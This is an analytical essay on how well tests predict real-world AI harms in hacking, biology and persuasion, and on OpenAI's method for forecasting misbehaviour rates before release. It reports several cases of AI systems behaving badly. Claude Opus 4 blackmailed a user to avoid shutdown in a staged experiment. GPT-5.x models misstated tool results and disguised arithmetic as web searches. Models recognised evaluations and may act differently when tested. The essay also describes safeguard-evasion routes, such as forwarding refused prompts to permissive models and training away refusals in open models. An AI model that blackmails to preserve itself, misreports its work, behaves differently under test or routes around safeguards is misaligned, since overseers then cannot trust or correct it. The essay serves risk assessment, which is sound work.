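One explanation is that defenders used the same ability. The company Palo Alto Networks, for example, said that AI models had done the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks. But announcing a flaw informs attackers, who can use it against anyone slow to install the fix. *WordPress Exploitation Underway (CVE-2026-63030)* (Ullrich, 2026) describes a serious flaw in WordPress, software that many websites run on, which attackers began using shortly after it was announced in July 2026. If defenders find and announce twice as many flaws, the number that attackers exploit could double even if attackers are no more skilled.

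Attackers may also lag behind what models can do. Lone criminals were using the methods of the 2025 espionage campaign less than a year later, so any delay while attackers learn new methods probably lasts months. Limited access to stronger models may delay them longer, since the attackers in Anthropic's reports were using weaker models than Project Glasswing's members were.

Finally, threat reports on hacking miss some attacks for the same reasons that reports on propaganda miss some campaigns. Hackers can also use stolen accounts, which makes them look to the AI company like the accounts' owners. Victims may not discover a break-in for months, and they often can't tell whether AI was involved. The total number of AI-assisted attacks is therefore uncertain, but it would be hard for a catastrophe to go unnoticed.

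The first two explanations lead to different forecasts for 2027. Attackers can now download open models with advanced hacking abilities. If lack of access to a strong model was their main limit, the number of flaws they exploit should rise faster than the number of flaws recorded. If the number exploited stays level while AI continues to uncover more flaws, defenders are probably keeping up.

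## Do high scores in biology and persuasion mean more harm outside the test?

A model with the right software can carry out much of a hacking attack by itself. In biology and persuasion, the model's answer can lead to harm only through a person, who has to do the laboratory work, or read an argument and change their mind. Researchers can study this step with volunteers to check whether a high score means that people achieve more with the model, before asking whether anyone uses it to cause harm.

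### What written biology tests leave out

Most biology tests for language models consist of written questions. Some ask for facts, and others ask how to plan a given experiment or what went wrong in it. Leading models already outperform experts on several of these tests. Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* describes a study in which ChatGPT did better than most expert virologists on difficult questions about laboratory procedures.

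A high score on a biology test is weak evidence that a beginner could use the model to produce a working virus. That takes equipment and repeated practice as well as knowledge, and Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai, compared viruses to complex machines. The test questions also come from experts who know the technical terms, while a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice that an answer is wrong.

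Early studies of uplift were mostly about planning on paper, and their conclusions differed. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) contrasts two publications from the research organisation RAND. One, from 2024, found that language models brought no statistically significant improvement in planning a biological attack. The other, from December 2025, concluded that current models increase the risk of biological weapons. The two used different methods and measured different outcomes, so the later one doesn't show that the earlier one was wrong. The few early studies of people working in a laboratory were small, short or both.

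### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial. In summer 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to work in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. All of them could use the internet. About half, chosen at random, could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The others could not use AI. Everyone worked alone, was given goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked.

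The main outcome was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type not known to cause disease. These tasks stand in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it.

Hardly anyone expected this result. The table compares it with the figures the team used to plan the trial and with a survey of biology experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests.

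| Share completing the core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Both sets of forecasts were too high for both groups, so the forecasters underestimated how hard the work is for beginners. They also expected AI to more than double the completion rate, but the trial found no sign of that on the main outcome.

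The other results were more favourable to AI. Of the people with AI, 69% grew cells, compared with 55% of those without it. A gap at least this large would appear about 6% of the time by chance alone, so it narrowly missed the usual standard of 5%. The gap met that standard among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, of whom 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without it. People with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the four main laboratory tasks into 22 steps, the group with AI was ahead on 21 of them.

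They then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% chance that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. AI may therefore have slightly lowered the chance of success, left it unchanged or more than doubled it, but it probably didn't triple it.

The trial found no significant difference in completion of the core tasks, but so few people finished them that it could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only 36% of the time. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the trial would have detected the effect 73% of the time.

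### Why didn't the scores carry over?

The participants' conversations with the models partly explain the results. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. People with AI ordered their first materials for that task sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them.

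People may also have used the models badly. Everyone took a four-hour course on language models beforehand, but 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture to the model. Still, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less, so more use might not have helped.

These explanations lead to different forecasts for newer models. If wrong DNA sequences were the main obstacle, better models could remove it. Hong and colleagues mention specialised biology models that make far fewer such errors. If manual skill was the main obstacle, a higher score on written questions would change little.

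The models in the trial are now old. Participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks. In roughly the year after the trial, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to over 40%. That index doesn't test biology, but the increase is a good reason not to treat a result from mid-2025 as a limit on what people could do with models from late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

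The trial was also easier in some ways than acting alone would be. Participants had a laboratory and a stock of materials, and they didn't have to combine the tasks into one project. Someone outside the trial would have to find the equipment and materials first. A forecast of harm based on the trial could be too high because it leaves out that difficulty, or too low because AI might help people overcome it, which the trial didn't measure.

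### Crossing a threshold without proof

Developers acted before the trial's results were out. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025, OpenAI executives said they expected some successors to the o3 model to reach the "high" risk level in biology. The company was worried about "novice uplift", where a model lets people with little scientific knowledge do what previously took training. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, it treated the version that reasons before answering as having reached this level and turned on the matching safeguards. It said this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

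This decision is compatible with the trial, since Hong and colleagues couldn't rule out a useful amount of help and OpenAI hadn't claimed to have found any. But a precautionary decision is weak evidence of how dangerous the model is, and a reader who sees "high" on a list of ratings could easily mistake it for a measurement.

A model's risk rating can also change while the model stays the same. According to *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, OpenAI lowered GPT-5's rating in autumn 2025, although employees had kept finding problematic answers after the release.

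Anthropic has a lower threshold for help with existing biological and chemical weapons and a higher one for help with new ones. In September 2026 the company treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

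His doubt is reasonable, because the higher threshold is even harder to test than the lower one. Testers can compare a model's advice on known work with what experts already know to be right, but they have no such knowledge to compare with advice on something new, and nobody could safely build the weapon to find out whether the advice works. A trial like the one in Cambridge would also make little sense for the higher threshold, since the people most likely to create something new with AI are trained scientists.

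### Who has asked for dangerous help?

The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons since summer 2025. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarizes the Journal's findings. Most of the requests concerned poisons. Experts in biology and terrorism reviewed the exchanges and judged some answers "deadly accurate", and the instructions were reportedly simple enough for a high school student. OpenAI banned the users but didn't notify the authorities. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* reports that people made similar requests to Claude, Gemini and Grok.

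The tests before release had raised the possibility that some people would ask and that the model would sometimes answer, and both happened. But we can learn little from this about how common such requests are. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, so a few hundred people is roughly one user in a million. The true number must be higher, because the count covers only people the company noticed.

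Asking a model for dangerous information is also far from attempting to use it. Some of these users may have been curious, writing a thriller or testing the safeguards. Others were clearly more serious. Antena 3's *WSJ*, a Romanian summary of the investigation, mentions a user who got detailed instructions for making the poison ricin and then said they intended to kill their parents. Even that person would have needed to get the materials, follow the instructions correctly and use the poison, and the published accounts don't report that anyone did.

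The laboratory trial suggests that an accurate answer wouldn't get most beginners through complicated work with cells and viruses. But the trial didn't test poisons, which most of the requests were about, so it isn't a reason to worry less about them.

Pearl points out that a would-be poisoner also has other sources of information. He cites a report that members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping and then used them in an attack. He suspects that a good book on motocross would have worked as well. A chatbot would help more than a book if it corrected mistakes that would otherwise have stopped someone.

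### Scientists, not novices

Two months later, Anthropic described five cases in which people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, the users were working scientists, and the company said it couldn't "assert that they intended harm". None of these users resembled the novice in the developers' thresholds.

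Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* reports that one researcher spent several weeks using Claude to plan research on how bird flu adapts to mammals, exchanging thousands of messages with it. Such research could help scientists recognise a dangerous strain in nature, or help someone make one. Anthropic's filters had blocked the researcher from using its more capable models, and the company estimated that the weaker ones gave only limited help, mostly with data analysis and study design.

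In another case, Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. The application described the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute. The request had come through an intermediary service that forwarded prompts to more permissive models whenever Claude refused them. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator soon returned under new identities. Claude's safeguards worked, but they may not have stopped the researchers from getting help.

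In *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, David Stiefel, who works on biosecurity at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, treats Anthropic's report as clear evidence that some people will try to misuse AI. He is right about the report as a whole, which also covers hacking and fraud, but the evidence for biology is weaker because nobody has established what these scientists wanted. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that people don't announce that they want to kill everybody "in a comic book kind of way", according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*.

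The cases raise a question about which people to study. Trials of uplift in biology have mostly recruited novices, since the fear was that AI would give many more people dangerous skills. A trained scientist can spot wrong answers, ask better questions and handle cells, so the same model might help an expert much more than it helped the beginners in Cambridge. But an expert also needs less help, so the improvement could be smaller.

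### A better persuader than the champions

For persuasion, the results from people are at least as striking as those from tests. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and people argue for positions on British policy. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

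The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, because the best could win £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the topics and had paid time to research them. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the unrelated chat, and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
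| The best performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI moved opinion by about 13 points in each comparison. The debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them, and could see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They did slightly better afterwards, but the improvement was not statistically significant, and AI still led by 4.1 points.

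In a further experiment, AI and 18 canvassers from a British fundraising company asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. This is stronger evidence than a rating on a scale because people gave up real money, although it was a small amount that they had only just received.

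AI's lead came mainly from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, it did only as well as the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed people's opinions more, but people were bad at telling which claims were false. Inaccurate claims persuaded them about as well as accurate ones.

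A typical conversation had about six and a half replies from the AI, totaling about 1,900 words. The participants were paid and stayed, though they may not have read everything. Outside a study, many people would have left the conversation.

The effect also faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked many of the same people again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. For donations, they found no remaining effect of either AI or canvassers about four and a half months later.

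Other experiments show that AI can persuade the people it talks to. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. The size of the effect depends on the subject. PsyPost reports on trials in which a conversation of about six minutes moved Americans' support for a presidential candidate by nearly four points out of 100. That is large for politics but far below the 13 points for policies, perhaps because people had firmer opinions about the candidates.

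### Persuasion in everyday use

Outside an experiment, a chatbot could also try to persuade people covertly. For example, a company could secretly set a popular chatbot to argue against users' opinions on an economic policy whenever the topic came up.

In the experiments, the whole conversation was about the policy. The covert chatbot would have to wait for the topic to come up, so weeks of daily use may give it less opportunity to persuade than they seem to. The records of ChatGPT use showed that people mostly want advice, information or help with writing, and someone who has asked for a recipe is unlikely to read 300 words on tariffs.

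Hiding the aim would probably weaken the arguments too. If Hackenburg and colleagues are right that AI persuades mainly by supplying many claims, a chatbot that had to stay inconspicuous couldn't use its main strength. Any effect could also fade between conversations. Repeated conversations might instead sustain the effect or increase it, a question Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future research.

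Little of the evidence comes from everyday settings like this. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that research on AI persuasion has mostly examined what happens when people have to engage with a message. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate two steps that persuasion needs: people must receive a message, and then accept it. For a whole population, the average change in opinion is roughly

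average change = r · e

where r is the share of people who have the conversation and e is the average effect on them. Suppose a campaign gets 2% of voters to talk to its chatbot for a quarter of an hour, and each conversation moves opinion by 13 points. The average across all voters moves by 0.02 × 13 = 0.26 points. If only 1.9 of the 13 points survive until the election, it moves by 0.04.

A test of persuasiveness measures e, and the results suggest e is already high. No test of the model alone can measure r. In an extreme example, the Rybar tweets came from one prompt but reached audiences of very different sizes.

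By the same formula, if half of all voters used the secretly adjusted chatbot and each moved by only 1 point, the average would move by 0.5 points, about twice as much as in the campaign example. A weak influence that reaches a very large number of people may therefore be more dangerous than the most persuasive conversation. This is only an illustration. Users might notice the adjustment and stop using the chatbot, and an effect on opinions about one economic policy may not carry over to votes.

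Hackenburg and colleagues also say that AI persuasion has limited reach, because platforms verify accounts and people have limited attention. They add that AI might let small charities compete with richer organisations, so a persuasive model isn't harmful in itself. This makes it hard to list persuasion as a dangerous capability. An AI safety researcher told Fortune (2025) that the risk is hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than help with weapons, and that a company could reasonably handle it through its terms of service.

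### Forecasting an attack that has never happened

Researchers can repeat a persuasion experiment, but they can't repeat a mass-casualty attack, and there are no past attacks with AI-designed biological weapons to count. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that the main difficulty is that analysts can't list all the catastrophes that might occur, let alone give each one a probability. People also tend to assume that the future will resemble the worst thing they have seen. Carpenter and colleagues suggest inventing scenarios systematically and then having people estimate the likelihood and cost of each, as insurers do.

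A few quiet years are weak evidence of safety. If attacks occurred independently at a constant average rate of λ per year, the chance of seeing none in t years would be

P(none) = e^(−λt)

About four years have passed since ChatGPT's release. If attacks happened once every four years on average, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none in that time. At three attacks every four years, the chance would still be 5%. The lack of attacks so far therefore rules out only a very high rate, and it is even weaker evidence about newer models, since the rate may change as they improve.

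Forecasters can also look at similar fears from the past. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American leaders worried greatly about terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. Over the next two decades, terrorists only experimented with crude weapons that killed few people, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future*. The article still predicts that AI and synthetic biology will make pathogens available to terrorists who could not have created them before. A more sceptical article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point argues that terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt.

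Terrorists' use of AI so far fits that preference. For *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, who said the group had used the leading chatbots since 2023 to operate captured weapons, make bombs deadlier, study failed attacks and avoid detection. These accounts rely on memory, and it is hard to say how much more effective AI made the group's attacks. But a test that measured only whether a model could help cause a pandemic would have missed all of these uses. Juelich notes that they haven't reached a catastrophic level, though she warns that small gains can add up.

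She also co-wrote *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in October 2026. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out how it could have happened. The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled attack may occur, whether by biological, chemical or digital means.

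Stephen Casper, another co-author, explained some of the group's expectations in a Harvard Gazette interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). The group counts an attack as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over a billion dollars in damage. These thresholds resemble those in some AI laws and prevent later arguments about whether an event was big enough to count.

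Casper thinks such an attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. He bases this more on access than on ability. A company that controls its model can combine filters, monitoring and bans, and he considers the best of these defences strong. With an open model, anyone can train away the refusals for a few thousand dollars at most, and he says a search on Hugging Face returns about 15,000 models already altered in this way.

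This forecast would be wrong only if an attacker used a closed model with good safeguards, but after a disaster, most people would conclude that the safeguards had been poor. To test the forecast fairly, someone would have to rate each company's safeguards beforehand, for example by how many hours skilled testers need to get past them.

Casper is much less precise about when harm will happen than about when models will gain dangerous abilities. He told the Harvard Gazette that "something's eventually going to happen", which no number of years without harm could refute. He also sees credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now", but he gives no probability, which makes that forecast harder to score. Open models usually trail closed ones by about six months, so he expects an open model with the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas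 2026. Testers will be able to check that within weeks, without waiting for anyone to misuse the model.

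## Can a developer predict before release how often a model will misbehave?

A developer can check its forecast of how often a model will misbehave soon after release, without waiting for criminals or terrorists to act. Misbehaviour includes both giving forbidden help, such as advice on violence, and doing things that no user asked for, such as inventing facts. If a company predicts that its model will lie about its work in one answer in a thousand, it can count such answers in its own records.

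Many well-known tests of misbehaviour don't predict how often a model will misbehave after release. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave AI models access to a fictional user's emails, which revealed that he was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* points out that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had tried repeatedly, which most news coverage failed to emphasise. The experiment showed that Opus 4 could blackmail someone, but not whether it would do so in one conversation in a thousand or one in a billion.

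To estimate how often a model will misbehave, testers need realistic requests, and enough of them to trigger rare failures. Researchers at Anthropic have worked mainly on the problem of having too few requests, and researchers at OpenAI mainly on making requests realistic.

### Extrapolating from the most dangerous requests

A test may contain a few hundred or a few thousand requests, while the most popular models answer billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast a model's behaviour at the larger scale from tests at the smaller one. They relied on the randomness in a model's answers, which means that a model may refuse a request 999 times and give a harmful answer the thousandth time. The elicitation probability of a request x, written p(x), is the chance that a single answer to it shows the behaviour being studied.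 They used these probabilities to define three measures of risk.

| Measure | Question | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | How dangerous is the most dangerous of n requests? | The largest p(xᵢ) |
| Behaviour frequency | What share of requests produce the behaviour routinely? | The share with p(x) above a threshold τ, such as 0.5 |
| Aggregate risk | If the model answers n requests once each, how likely is at least one harmful answer? | 1 − ∏(1 − p(xᵢ)) |

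Even if each request is unlikely to draw a harmful answer, the risk across many requests can be large, just as someone who keeps retrying a task can become likely to succeed.

Much of the risk often comes from a few requests, so Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the top of the range only. Let p(n) be the elicitation probability that just one request in n reaches. They convert it into a score,

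ψ(n) = −log(−log p(n))

and assume that the scores of the most dangerous requests follow a straight line:

log(1/n) = a · ψ(n) + b

They estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to larger values of n. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. In terms of probabilities, the line is a power law,

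−log p(n) = c · n^(−k)

with k = −1/a and c = e^(b/a).

The risk can grow quickly as the number of requests increases. Suppose, for illustration, that the worst request in a hundred has a 1 in 100 million chance of drawing a harmful answer, and the worst in a thousand has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros has halved from eight to four. Under the power law, it halves again with every further tenfold increase in requests, so the worst request in ten thousand would have a 1 in 100 chance.

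| Number of requests | Chance of a harmful answer to the worst one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

Among 100,000 questions, the worst one would get a harmful answer about once every ten times it was asked. A tester who asked each of the first 1,000 questions once would almost certainly see no harmful answer and might conclude that the model was safe.

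A chance of 1 in 100 million is too small to measure by collecting answers, so Jones and colleagues mostly calculated how likely the model was to produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model. They had another Claude model write 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They then made forecasts from small samples of these requests and compared the forecasts with the results for much larger samples.

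When forecasting the worst of 90,000 requests from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes and models tested, 72% were. A forecast within a factor of ten could still put a true chance of 1 in 100 at 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates matter because they may lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

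In a more realistic version, Jones and colleagues collected actual answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key word from the instructions. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst request would succeed in more than half of attempts.

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* also tested forecasts of actions that nobody had asked the model to take. It gave the model 100,000 different descriptions of its job and personality, along with multiple-choice questions in which one answer showed an unwanted tendency, such as seeking power. In one question, the model could either create new policies for an organisation or analyse the existing ones. The forecasts of the highest probability of an unwanted choice had an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method. When the small sample used for the forecast contained no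 sign of trouble, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18 respectively. A model's choice between two written options may also differ from what it does when it can act.

A more basic limit is that the forecast can be accurate only if the test requests resemble the ones people will send. Jones and colleagues drew the small and large samples from the same source, so only the number of requests changed. Real attackers change their wording when a model refuses, and other users find new things to ask.

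### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The most realistic requests available are those people sent to the previous model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Marcus Williams and colleagues at OpenAI, describes how to use them. Let Y be the previous model and X the one the developer wants to release.

1. The developer takes a random sample of recent conversations with Y, without identifying details. It keeps each one up to a message from the user and deletes everything after that.
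2. X writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated auditor searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed.
4. The developer fixes the instructions for a set of AI graders, which count how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. If the developer releases X, the same graders count misbehaviour in real conversations with it, and the developer compares the two sets of rates.

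Williams and colleagues write X → Y for model X's replies to conversations that people had with model Y. They use the rate of a kind of misbehaviour c in these replies, r_c(X → Y), to forecast its rate after X is released, r_c(X). If graders find invented facts in 30 out of 10,000 simulated replies, the forecast is 300 per 100,000 replies.

The team applied this to four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, of which eleven were forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty. The forecasts don't cover business accounts, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, conversations with attached files, or users who hadn't agreed to let OpenAI use their data, because the sample left these out.

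### How accurate were the forecasts?

The simplest forecast is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real requests that had made earlier models misbehave, covering nine kinds of forbidden content. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

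Much of the gap comes from extremist content, which accounts for three of the hard prompts' six failures. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of the prompts on that subject, so the test predicted no change, but the rate in real use changed by a factor of between 2.5 and 18 in all three cases. In the ten cases where the hard prompts did predict a change, they were right seven times and the simulation was right nine times, but ten cases are too few to show how much better the simulation is.

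The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Real rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing results from tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
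| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three releases, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so any sensible forecast would correlate well with the real rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

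To compare these two forecasts, the team gave each one a penalty. If graders find K cases in N replies, a forecast rate of p gets a penalty of

−K · log p − (N − K) · log(1 − p)

which is larger the more surprising the real count would be if p were correct. The simulation had the smaller penalty for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average penalty was no smaller. It did much better than the old rates on false claims about tools and much worse on invented facts, and these two differences nearly cancelled out. Most of the remaining difference came from calculator hacking.

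The simulation was more useful where behaviour changed. Its error was smaller than the old rate's for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine more stable kinds. A developer would ideally use the simulation for the kinds that will change and the old rate for the rest, but doesn't know before release which kinds will change.

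Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The forecasts in the table come from April. The March forecasts, the only ones the team made before the release, had a slightly larger average penalty than GPT-5.2's old rates. They did better than the estimates based on the hard prompts, but by a margin that could easily be due to chance. The April forecasts also did better than those estimates, by a margin that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. But the team found and corrected an error in the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat this result as confirmed.

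### Why some forecasts missed

In calculator hacking, a model uses a web browser tool to do arithmetic while pretending to search the web. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran their auditor on a simulation of that release and found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have used the method to detect it before release. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that calculator hacking would become much rarer. Instead it became three times as common, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

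To find out why, the team had GPT-5.4 answer conversations that people had actually had with GPT-5.4, written X → X. This lets us split the error in two:

r(X → Y) / r(X) = [r(X → Y) / r(X → X)] × [r(X → X) / r(X)]

The first fraction on the right measures the error from using conversations with the old model, and the second measures the error from differences between the simulation and the real product. For example, if old conversations double the forecast and an unrealistic simulation cuts it to a quarter, the forecast is half the true rate. The two errors can also cancel out, making a poor simulation look accurate.

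For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the simulation. With a perfect copy of the real product, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since corrected. If they are right, later forecasts should be clearly better, and repeating the comparison for a new release would test this.

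The choice of conversations still made some difference. The same model's rate of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week than rates varied from one model to the next, though OpenAI also changed its instructions to the models during that time. The team sampled conversations from a long period and now thinks using the most recent ones might have been better.

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots. A coding agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task, for example to read a file or send a request over a network, and each result affects what it does next. A developer can't safely let an unreleased model do this on live systems, because it might cause the damage the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had another model make up plausible tool results. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier results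 and read-only access to network services.

The researchers tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. Another model was shown pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated run in 11.6% of pairs when the tool simulator had none of these aids and in 49.5% when it had them all, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But simulated runs that look real to a model may still give the wrong rate of misbehavior, because a small detail in a tool's result can cause an agent to misbehave.

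### Forecasts by outsiders

Only OpenAI has recent ChatGPT conversations, so nobody else can fully repeat these forecasts. Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute called WildChat, a set of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to make their chats public. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new replies to 100,000 of these conversations.

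Predictions from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat predictions also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with about half for guessing. This result is modest but useful to outsiders, who could run the same conversations through models from several companies. WildChat contains little of the work that people now give to agents, because its users were talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

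Outsiders also usually can't read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. When the graders judged without it, the average error for dishonesty and similar misbehaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It is a problem for forecasting because the model may then behave differently than it would with real users. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 during several ordinary tests of ability and behaviour, and during real conversations.

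| Measure | Ordinary tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, asked to classify the transcript afterwards, calls it a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| The chain of thought mentions a test of the model's behaviour | 1.2–26.8%, in tests of behaviour | 0.018% |
| The chain of thought discusses how someone will check or grade the work | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The format was often enough to identify a test, for example an exam-style question or an instruction to save the answer under a particular file name. Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 misclassified as tests came from people doing homework or trying out the model.

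In simulated conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations. A simulated conversation looks about as much like a test as a real one does. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* concludes, less accurately, that the model doesn't realise it is in a test.

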